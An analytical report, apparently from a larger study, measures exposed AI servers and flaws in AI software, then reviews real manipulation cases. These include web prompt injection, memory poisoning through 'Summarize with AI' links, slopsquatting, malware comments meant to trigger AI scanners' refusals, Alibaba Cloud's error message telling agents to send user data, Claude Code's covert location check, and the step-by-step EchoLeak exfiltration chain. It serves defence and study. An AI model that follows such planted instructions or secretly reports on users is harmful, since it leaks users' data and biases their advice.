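Several teams have counted AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for 15 kinds of software. The scanning company Censys used a different list, and *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) summarises its results. Two counts cover only Ollama. The research group SentinelLABS published one, *Silent Brothers*, with Censys in January 2026. The security company Rapid7 ran the other, which *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes. Zhou's team has the largest checked sample of MCP servers, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports more thorough tests of a smaller one.

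| Source | Method and date | Count | Share without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Device search engine, then requests to samples, April 2025 | 320,102 AI services | About 43%, scaled up from the samples |
| SentinelLABS | Repeated scans over 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 Ollama hosts | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two device search engines, then a test connection, published May 2026 | 7,973 MCP servers | 40.6% |
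| Padilla | Eleven sources, then a test connection, July 2026 | 640 MCP servers | 23% of the 464 in one scan |
| Hinton, on Censys | Scan of all IPv4 addresses, July 2026 | 267,915 AI servers | Not given |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | Scan on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 Ollama servers | All, since it counted only open ones |

The 43 percent figure is calculated from results in Hou and colleagues' paper, which doesn't state it. They sent requests without a password to a sample of services for each kind of software, except two of the 15 kinds that they could not test this way, and recorded how many gave a proper answer. The rate was 80 percent for Ollama and 0.5 percent for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. Scaling up the samples gives about 133,000 open services out of 312,000, or 43 percent. Ollama makes up 94 percent of the open services, and the rate for all the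 other software combined is only about 5 percent.

Much of the measured exposure therefore comes from one program, Ollama, which has no login. SentinelLABS and Cornelißen explain that a new installation accepts requests only from its own machine, although Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as publicly reachable by default. The owner has to change a setting to open it to the internet. After that, anyone who finds it can use the models, and the owner pays for the electricity.

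Cyera estimated that 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed in May 2026, about 39 times as many as Rapid7 listed in November. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 hosts by including every one that appeared at any time in 293 days, and 36 percent of them appeared only once. More than half were on the kind of network that serves homes, where a computer's internet address can change, so the total may count some machines several times. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, accounted for 76 percent of all observations, and these matter more than the full total to an attacker looking for a server to use next week.

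SentinelLABS also reports that 48 percent of hosts advertise "tool calling", and treats this as a sign that they can run code and reach other systems. But Ollama gives that label to models that can write tool requests, whether or not the owner has connected any software to carry them out.

Rapid7's count is smaller but contains better evidence of intrusion. If an outsider loads or creates a model on an open server, the model appears in a list that anyone can read. Rapid7 found signs of outside access in that list on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8 percent. The lists on 3,091 servers contained odd marker names, some of which included the server's own address, and 1,817 servers had models that came from a bare internet address. Outsiders had evidently loaded or created models on many of these machines, though the traces don't show that anyone stole data.

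Hou's team found 320,102 services in April 2025 and Censys found 164,088 in October 2025, but these two broad counts can't show how exposure changed because they cover different software. Hou's includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which people use for all kinds of data analysis, and 6,206 "instances" that share two internet addresses. Censys's own figures are easier to compare with each other, and they rose by 63 percent in the nine months to July 2026.

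The largest item on Censys's list is n8n, with 113,926 servers. It began as a tool for automating office workflows, and its makers now also market it for AI. Censys could read the version number on 89 percent of these servers, and 76 percent of those, or roughly 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. An intruder may find stored passwords and keys there for every system that n8n connects, so an ordinary unpatched flaw could expose a company's mail and files without any attack on a model.

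### Several meanings of "no authentication"

Padilla reports that 91.8 percent of 414 tested MCP servers lack OAuth, a standard way of giving a program limited access to someone's account. But a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that let anyone use their tools, 106 of 464 (23 percent) did. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2 percent of the 36,769 AI services found by Mysterium, a VPN company, had an "HTTP authentication gate". The other 98 percent weren't necessarily open, because an application with its own login page can lack such a gate.

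Zhou's team sorted its 7,973 servers more usefully, by type of authentication. Of these, 3,233 had none, 2,312 used fixed keys and 2,428 used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The customer database was an exception. This matters for estimates of harm, because a count of open servers gives a demonstration server that reports the weather the same weight as a server full of customer records.

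Servers that require a login can also be vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some could let an attacker take over a user's linked account. The team could test only these 119 from start to finish, so the rate may differ among the other 2,309.

Padilla also found that 41.6 percent of the servers in one scan were gone three days later, and concludes that developers put MCP servers online quickly and without a security review. That may be true, but the scan results also seem unstable, and some of the missing servers may just have failed to answer the later scan. Between the two previous scans, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the number of candidate addresses grew by only 13 percent.

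### What scans miss and what they overcount

A scanner normally starts by looking for open ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) treats a response from an AI program's usual port only as a reason to check further, because another program may be using that port. Zhou's search produced 28,715 candidates, 3.6 times the number of live MCP servers.

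Security companies also run decoys, or honeypots, which imitate exposed servers to record attacks. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoys run by GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, mostly from people mapping exposed systems. Good decoys also look like real servers to scanners, so they inflate counts of exposed servers.

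Scans also miss almost everything on private networks, where a company's most valuable systems usually are. Attackers can still reach those systems. GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog* describes a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many computers. If a developer opened a malicious website or advertisement, the page or ad could use the browser to send commands to a Ray installation inside the company's network. The wholesaler could pass every external scan and still be vulnerable to this attack.

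Most of the companies behind these counts sell security products. Censys offers tools for finding exposed servers, and Mysterium sells VPNs. This gives them a reason to publicise the most worrying count, though it doesn't make their counts false. According to Hinton, Censys's report warns that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

### How many flaws need a language model

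Researchers can study published code to learn what kinds of flaws AI software has. An early study by Liu and colleagues (2024) examined frameworks that connect language models to other software. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code on the server, spread across 11 frameworks.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that need a language model from those that merely occur in AI software. LangChain, an orchestration framework, had a flaw of the first kind. Its component for maths questions asked the model to write code and then ran it, so an attacker could word a question to make the model write harmful code. A flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library was of the second kind. A specially made model file could run code while the library was loading it, without any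 model generating text.

The team collected 2,888 known flaws in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers checked how each one worked. Only 41, or 1.4 percent, needed a language model somewhere in the attack. Another 75 affected language-model software but could be exploited without the model. In an earlier collection of 1,229 flaws, 11, or 0.9 percent, needed a model. The 41 flaws were more serious than the rest, however, and just over half had the highest severity rating. In 20 of them, as in LangChain's, the software ran code or expressions that a model had written.

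Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, report a much higher figure. They searched a year of GitHub's security notices for terms related to language models, found 295 matches, and classified a sample of 100. Prompt injection played a part in 18 percent of the sample. Their search favoured software built around language models, while most of the flaws in Ma's collection had nothing to do with such models. Shifat's team also counted a risk if it contributed to the flaw, whereas Ma's team counted only attacks that couldn't work without the model.

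The two studies agree about the programming errors. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness. The most common were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of data, all known long before language models. This supports Schneier's view that the surrounding software is weaker than the model, at least by number of known flaws. But both collections contain only flaws that can be described as defects in specific code. An agent that follows instructions in a planted e-mail may have no such defect, so these proportions probably understate the model's share of the danger.

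Projects also repeat each other's mistakes. Dong and colleagues examined 251 public flaws from 18 projects. In 11 cases across seven projects, an outsider could make the server fetch any address they chose, which can reveal data from a private network. Nine flaws in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files. In one case, LLaMA-Factory, a program for training models, ran code hidden in a model add-on that a user supplied. Another training program, ms-swift, had the same flaw, although its code took a different route to the dangerous step.

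A conventional search for copied code would miss a match like that. Dong's team gave AI agents descriptions of known flaws and had them search other projects for equivalents. They found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, 11 of which the developers had acknowledged. An attacker can run the same kind of search on the day a flaw becomes public, so a fix in one project may put similar projects at risk until their developers check their own code.

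### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include calls to other functions. Opening a file from a stranger can therefore run the stranger's code. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's weights and a description of their layout.

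*Models Are Codes* (2024) examined a copy of Hugging Face that the Chinese company Ant Group maintains. More than 55 percent of the models used the unsafe pickle format or one built on it. In three months of scanning, the researchers found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading data. The study's percentages imply a total of roughly 659,000 models, so about one in 7,000 was malicious. Of the 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle. The other 15 hid code in a feature of the Keras library that lets developers add their own functions to a model, so refusing pickle files would not have stopped them.

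The unsafe share and the malicious share measure different things, and the gap between them depends on how researchers define "malicious". *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) uses the word for models that secretly do something dangerous, such as opening a network connection or running system commands, to affect the user. Security researchers sometimes upload such files as harmless demonstrations, which can be hard to tell from real attacks. The number of uploads is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since people mostly download well-known models.

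Hugging Face scans uploads for risky pickle instructions and flags them. These scans can find hidden code, but they can't detect a secret trigger in a model's behaviour, like those that Souly, Rando and colleagues trained. A safetensors file can contain a model with such a trigger, and a code scanner would find only numbers in it. Such triggers are specific to machine learning, whereas pickle's weakness is the same whatever kind of data the file contains.

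### Invented package names

Programmers install most of the code they use from public registries, by name. Attackers have long exploited this by registering misspellings of popular package names, or names that a company uses only for internal packages. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which gives attackers more names to register. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

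Spracklen and colleagues published the main study of invented package names in 2025. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), they put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open-source models didn't exist. When the team repeated questions that had produced an invented name, 43 percent of the names came back in all ten repetitions. Attackers need this repetition because publishing a package under an invented name only brings them victims if a model recommends that name again.

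The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and collects the package names in the answers.
2. The attacker looks up each name in the registry and keeps those that nobody owns, starting with the most frequent.
3. The attacker opens a free account and uploads a package under one of these names. Registries such as PyPI generally give an unused name to whoever asks first.
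4. A programmer or coding agent gets the same recommendation and installs the package, and the attacker's code runs with that user's permissions.

Suppose 5,000 people a month ask for help with a specialised task, a model recommends the invented package in 2 percent of its answers, and a quarter of those who see it install it. The attacker then reaches 25 computers a month for almost no money. A coding agent that installs packages without asking would raise that number, since it wouldn't check an unfamiliar package first.

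*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats Spracklen's test with the same prompts on newer models, and its title sums up the result. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer. They found that the most obvious defence, checking whether a recommended package exists, would miss half of the names they flagged, because those names were already in the registry as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which programmers use in their code as the name of a popular image library, although the package they should install is called Pillow.

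A lookalike isn't necessarily malicious, since people sometimes register such names to keep attackers from getting them. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, it passes every existence check. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that looks at ten features of the package's name and registry entry. With both checks, 76 percent of runs on 300 prompts produced code without invented packages. A company can get firmer protection by letting its programmers and agents install only packages from an approved list, but this causes a delay whenever someone needs a new one.

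### Flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, so that organisations can fix those first. The catalogue had 1,381 entries in July 2025. CISA added Langflow's code-checking flaw in May 2025 and at least three more Langflow flaws by August 2026. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the one added that August, which let strangers run code by combining several of Langflow's functions.

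LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, has three entries from 2026. It is an attractive target because it can hold the keys to all those companies' services. *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* covers the May entry, an SQL injection flaw that could expose such keys along with users' prompts. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports a command injection flaw. The third entry, from September, is a faulty login check. According to Forkast, when a key failed the check, LiteLLM fell back on another method and created an empty permission record, which later checks accepted.

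On the same day in September, CISA listed exploited flaws in two other pieces of software that AI systems use. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) identifies them as Kestra, which automates workflows, and Starlette, a general toolkit for building web services. LiteLLM, many MCP servers and the model-serving program vLLM all depend on Starlette, so a single flaw in it can affect several layers of the stack at once. CISA's catalogue also includes the Ray flaw that attackers can reach through a developer's browser.

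Together these make ten entries, less than 1 percent of the catalogue. Where the notices explain how an attack works, it exploits an ordinary fault, such as a missing login or unchecked input, without needing to manipulate a model. However, the catalogue is biased towards such faults. CISA lists a flaw only if it has an official identifier and a clear remedy. Prompt injection as a general weakness has neither, so attacks that use it could be frequent without appearing in the catalogue.

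## Observed attempts to manipulate AI systems and the interests behind them

Attempts to manipulate AI models seldom appear in CISA's catalogue, but researchers can search for traces of them in web pages, e-mail links and malicious programs. The wording of a planted instruction usually shows what its author wanted, and researchers can estimate from a careful search how often people make such attempts. It is much harder to find out whether any AI system followed the instructions, because the evidence is in private conversations and company logs.

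### Instructions on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly snapshot has 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs, forums and their comments. A simple search mainly turns up articles that explain prompt injection and quote examples. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one page in 100,000 would still produce 25,000 false alarms in a snapshot of 2.5 billion pages.

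Google therefore filtered the pages in three stages. Software first looked for familiar phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Google's Gemini model then assessed the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding unusual attacks, because a page with unfamiliar wording drops out at the first stage. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a server can send harmless text to an archive's crawler but malicious text to an AI agent.

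Much of what Google found was not criminal. Some website owners had planted pranks, such as the instruction to "tweet like a bird" quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Others wanted something useful, such as a reminder in AI summaries to check the facts. Businesses told assistants to promote them over their competitors, in one case with a long text apparently written by an automated marketing tool. Most of the owners who wanted to keep AI agents away simply asked them not to read the site, but one tried to lure them to a page that sends endless text, which could waste an agent's time and computing power.

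Google labelled only attempts at theft and destruction as malicious. A small number of pages tried to extract data, and the example Google shows was a website owner's experiment. Several other pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

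Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage. If the pages are independent of each other, the first scan would have to include about 90 malicious ones for a 32 percent rise to clearly exceed chance, and more if the same people had copied their text onto several pages. Snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't explain whether it adjusted for that.

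### Payment fraud and tools for sale

Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint's researchers found a web page with a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another page was written to steer agents to a donation link. A third text, found on many sites, seemed to be a test of which AI systems would respond. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and concluded that some of the people behind them were using organised tools. Forcepoint was hunting for attacks rather than sampling the web, so its examples show that people attempt payment fraud against agents, but not how many pages contain such attempts.

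*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into paying in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency suits a thief because no bank can reverse the payment and no money mule is needed. However, it limits the possible victims to agents that can pay that way. The wholesaler's purchasing assistant, for instance, can pay only through the company's bank.

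By the summer of 2026, criminals were also offering tools for this kind of attack by subscription. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes research by the security company Proofpoint on closed criminal forums where people were developing and advertising these tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covers the same trend. But an advertisement shows only that the seller hopes for customers, and sellers on criminal forums have good reason to exaggerate. Subscription renewals would be better evidence that the tools make money.

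### Text aimed at security software

Criminals were evading machine-learning systems long before there were AI agents to defraud. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined their methods in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), whose title refers to the pixel-by-pixel calculations common in laboratory attacks. One case study covered phishing pages that a security company's detector had trouble identifying. The detector used images of web pages to recognise imitations of well-known brands. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of a company's name or put a pattern in the background. These changes require only basic image software and no knowledge of the model.

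The case study supports Schneier's expectation that real attackers choose the easy way. It can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, though, because the sample included only pages that had attracted an analyst's attention, and a page that fooled the detector completely might never have attracted any. Some of the blurred logos may also have been careless work rather than attempts at evasion.

Text aimed at a language model leaves less doubt about intent. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* described a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine to download and install further malware. The script contained a comment, a line that the computer ignores when it runs the program, asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. According to the security company ESET, the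 comment was meant to trigger the safety rules of any language model that analysed the script, so that the model would refuse to examine the rest of the code.

Several Python packages had contained similar text in June. The security company Socket explained that the trick can work on scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model without clearly separating it from their own instructions. Defenders can easily counter it by treating a refusal as a warning sign and passing the file to another tool or a person. The planted comment would then make the malware easier to catch. It is unclear how often the trick has worked, partly because a scanner that failed to analyze a file would have reported nothing.

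Researchers can help fill that gap by testing text taken from real attacks. In March 2026, Cloudflare found hidden instructions aimed at its detection systems in scripts on its platform for running customers' code. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes how its researchers then inserted varying amounts of such text into known malicious scripts to measure how it affected several language models' assessments. Such a test can estimate how well the method works on a given model, but not how many harmful scripts have already escaped detection this way.

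### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

The clearest field evidence of manipulation by ordinary businesses comes from Microsoft. In February 2026, its security researchers reported on 60 days of links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic. They found 50 different prompts with which 31 companies had tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and software, and one sold security products. Microsoft, which calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning", found no hackers or scammers among the senders.

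The method relies on a feature that many assistants offer for convenience. A web link can include a prompt, which the assistant fills in when someone opens the link. The manipulation then works as follows:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. The link behind the button contains a request to summarise the article and to remember the company as a trusted source.
2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens in the reader's own account and processes the whole prompt.
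3. The assistant writes the summary. If it also acts on the second request, it saves the company's name among the reader's preferences.
4. In later conversations, the assistant's software copies those preferences into the context. When the reader asks for advice on a related subject, the model may favour the company.

Readers can see the full prompt by hovering over the button, but few are likely to check. Weeks after clicking the button, they would have no obvious reason to connect a recommendation with that click.

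The second step gets around a common defence. Developers train models to give a user's request more weight than text on a web page, but here the company's sentence arrives as part of the user's request. CaMeL would probably have the same problem, because it treats the user's request as trusted. The assistant's software, unlike the model, can detect that a prompt came from a link, so it could refuse to save anything from such a prompt or ask the user first.

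Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free code package called CiteMET and website plugins, so companies don't need to work out the technique themselves. Promoters describe the tools as search marketing for language models and a way to build "presence in AI memory". A plugin costs each company almost nothing, which fits the expectation that lawful manipulators will outnumber criminals.

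The count of 31 companies is probably too low, because Microsoft looked only at links in e-mail and many of these buttons are on websites. Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "as a trusted source", but this may be a result of how it searched. The search query it published for other security teams selects links containing such words, and if its own researchers used a similar query, they would have missed subtler prompts.

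Microsoft also can't tell how many purchases the prompts influenced. Suppose 20,000 people read a packaging company's blog post and 3 percent click the button. If the assistant saves the request for half of those 600 people, 300 people have an assistant with a biased memory. If one in 20 of them later asks about packaging, and the recommendation changes the choice of one in five of those, the company gains three customers. Microsoft observed the links that start this process. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot.

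Some of the prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice, where a biased answer can be especially harmful. Microsoft also warns that a site labelled as trusted may have a comment section. An assistant told to trust the site might then give extra weight to strangers' comments, including those from people with worse intentions than the company that planted the label.

### Hidden text from authors and job applicants

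About 25 years ago, search marketers used white text on a white background to hide extra keywords from readers. According to Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, the technique has now appeared in a US court filing. Individuals with something at stake have also adopted it.

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions hidden in white or extremely small text in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most told an AI reviewer to give a positive review or to mention no weaknesses. One professor defended the practice as a way to expose "lazy reviewers" who use AI although many conferences prohibit it. This might explain why an author would hide an instruction, but a trap for lazy reviewers doesn't need to ask for praise. Rao and colleagues had proposed a more neutral version in the same year, in which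 the conference itself hides an instruction in each paper. The instruction makes a language model include a particular phrase in its review, so that the organisers can recognise reviews that reviewers did not write themselves.

The 17 papers are too few to suggest that the practice was common. The count also includes only papers whose hidden instructions a journalist could find. Nobody knows how many reviewers gave these papers to a language model or whether the instructions changed any decisions.

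Estimates for job applications are much higher. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, estimated that 1 percent of the CVs it processed in the first half of that year contained such a trick. The staffing company ManpowerGroup reported finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10 percent of those it scans with AI. The two companies have different applicants and may be counting different things. Hidden text can be an instruction to a language model or a list of skills copied from the job advertisement, which would also have fooled older keyword software.

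Both figures count detected attempts, which usually failed. Some applicants have credited the trick with getting them interviews, but they can't know this without sending the same CV to similar employers with and without the hidden text. An applicant may also have a fairer motive than a fraudster. If software rejects most candidates before a person reads their applications, a qualified candidate may see hidden keywords as a way to reach a human. The employer still gets a worse ranking, and honest applicants lose places to dishonest ones.

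### Artists who alter their images

Authors and applicants want a model to judge them favourably, while some artists want to make their work useless for training. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two free tools for these artists. Glaze alters a picture slightly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong artistic style. Nightshade, a more aggressive tool released in January 2024, can alter a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but an image model detects the features of a cat. Because the caption still describes a dog, a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when someone asks for a dog.

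In laboratory tests, Shan and colleagues (2024) needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, responded to one such request. Like the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues, this is a tiny fraction of a training set. An attacker who targets a single subject needs few examples because only a small share of the training pictures deals with it.

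Nightshade reportedly had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. The downloads are good evidence that many people wanted to resist or were at least curious, but they don't show that anyone published altered pictures, that a developer collected them or that they damaged a model. Developers can also counter such tools. In 2025, Foerster and other researchers presented LightShed, which in tests recognised pictures treated with Nightshade almost perfectly and could remove much of the protection.

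Nightshade might still achieve its purpose. Its inventors wanted to make training on pictures without permission more expensive, so that developers would be more willing to pay for a licence. A developer that has to check every picture for alterations bears some of that cost even if it catches them all. The size of the cost in practice is unclear because developers rarely disclose what they filter out of their training data.

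### Disputes over distillation

AI developers also object when competitors train on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

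Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach with an AI agent. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or similar prompts sent at the same time. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's logs, so they can't check how it decided which accounts belonged to which company. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it used the episode to argue for restricting AI chip exports to China.

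Critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained models on other people's work. In 2025, it had agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. That makes its complaint look inconsistent but has no bearing on whether the three companies used false accounts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have mattered much for its models. In this case, unlike with planted text, the provider can see that the other side obtained what it asked for, but not how much the answers improved a rival's model.

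The dispute later drew in Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *Claude Code内置监控后门引发信任崩塌* (钟, 2026), an opinionated article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba's model team, in material for the US government, of large-scale distillation. In July 2026, developers who took apart Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found that some versions secretly checked whether a computer was likely to be in China. The code looked at the time zone and network settings, then hid the result in ordinary requests to Anthropic's servers. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the code existed, said it was meant to detect distillation and access through forbidden intermediaries, and announced that the company had begun removing it.

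China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" risk, and Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. "Backdoor" often means a hidden way for an outsider to take control of a system, whereas the code in Claude Code, as described, reported information about the user. But users had not agreed to this, and a coding agent can usually read many files on a computer. Alibaba's decision also had a commercial side. 陈 (2026), in *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？*, notes that the company recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, as a replacement, and quotes an Alibaba cloud executive who called coding the company's most important direction.

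### Alibaba Cloud's messages to AI agents

Five months later, Alibaba's cloud service was sending AI agents questions about the computers they ran on. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer in China whose AI agent had spent about an hour using the service's official command-line tool for routine queries about storage, databases and bills. In early December, the tool began answering some queries with a long error message in English that contained instructions for the agent.

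The message asked the agent to send the user's login name and e-mail address, the computer's public IP address and the location of the project's code. It also asked for the agent's name, model, task, instructions and available tools. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the message named Claude Code's settings file as a place to look. An agent that refused would be denied service, while one that complied would supposedly get further requests approved, but the developer sent nothing.

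To find out where the message came from, he repeated the request with another program and checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud. His computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept the connection and change the answer. The message appeared only when a request carried the exact identifying text of the official tool, and a small change to that text brought back ordinary errors. He ran all of these checks on his own computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud soon confirmed that it had sent the message.

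The company said on the social network Weibo on 2 December that the developer's agent had triggered a defence against abuse by making requests at a high rate. It said the questions were meant to help distinguish suspicious automation from normal use, and that it would use the answers only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and would no longer send them as prompts.

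It is unusual for a sender to confirm both the act and a motive. Researchers normally have to infer the purpose of a planted instruction from its wording, as Google did. But the explanation doesn't fit all the facts. If the rate of requests triggered the message, a single request with the right identifying text should not have produced it. The earlier hour of heavy use may have caused the developer's connection to be flagged, but nobody has established that. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent the data, and the company has not disclosed whether it received any.

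About 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began, the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text, with the same error code. Cornelißen reports that Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a website whose owner pays researchers to find flaws. Alibaba Cloud may have been behind that website too, or both may have used text from a common source, but no one has confirmed a connection. There is also no evidence that the December message was retaliation for the hidden checks in Claude Code, although both companies had secretly tried to learn who was using an agent and where.

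One remedy for Willison's trifecta, blocking requests to unfamiliar addresses, does not cover this case, because the address for the stolen data belonged to Alibaba Cloud itself, which the agent had to contact to do its job. Cornelißen therefore recommends that the software around the agent allow file access and outgoing data only when the user's own task requires them, never because a tool's response contains instructions to do so. This rule would have let the agent read its bills while keeping its instructions and the user's e-mail address on the computer.

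## Incident reports traced step by step

The public evidence about Alibaba Cloud's message covers only the attempt, but some incident reports follow an attack through to the damage. Headlines use "hack" and "breach" whether researchers demonstrated a flaw without harming anyone, an attacker tried something with no known damage, or a victim lost money or data. Each heading below therefore gives the kind of report along with the case.

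At each step of an attack, the model, other software, a person's decision or a different incentive could have stopped it. An incentive here is a reason someone had to leave a weakness in place or keep quiet about it. Many steps have more than one weak point.

### EchoLeak, a flaw shown by researchers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's e-mails, files and chats. In January 2025, the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal data from it by sending a single e-mail. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, analyse the attack as a chain of bypasses. In general terms, it works like this:

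1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail whose instructions seem to address a human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through. The weak point is a model, though not the one that answers questions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject. The search software copies the stranger's e-mail into the context along with confidential documents. The weak point is other software, which does not keep the two apart.
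3. The model follows the planted instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The weak point is the model.
4. Copilot normally removes links to outside addresses, but it overlooks one way of writing them. The weak point is other software.
5. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's browser requests it automatically. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, forwards the request to the attacker. The weak point is again other software.

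Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the e-mail or follow a link. The attack does require the employee to use Copilot, which the company expects employees to do.

The attack depended on the model's mistake, but three of the five weak points were in ordinary software, and fixing any one of them would have stopped this particular attack. Willison (2025) counted EchoLeak as another instance of the lethal trifecta. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*, Copilot's default settings left customers exposed. Microsoft had an incentive to choose broad defaults, since an assistant that can search everything is more useful on the first day.

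Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025 and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. This is reassuring but hard for outsiders to check, because an employee whose data leaked this way might have seen nothing odd in the answer.

Another flaw, shown by researchers in July 2026, did not require the model to make a mistake. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company Manifold Security got Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, to read a user's Gmail. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but its code did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other browser extension could fake one. Manifold considered the flaw more serious for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because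 it would then read their mail silently.

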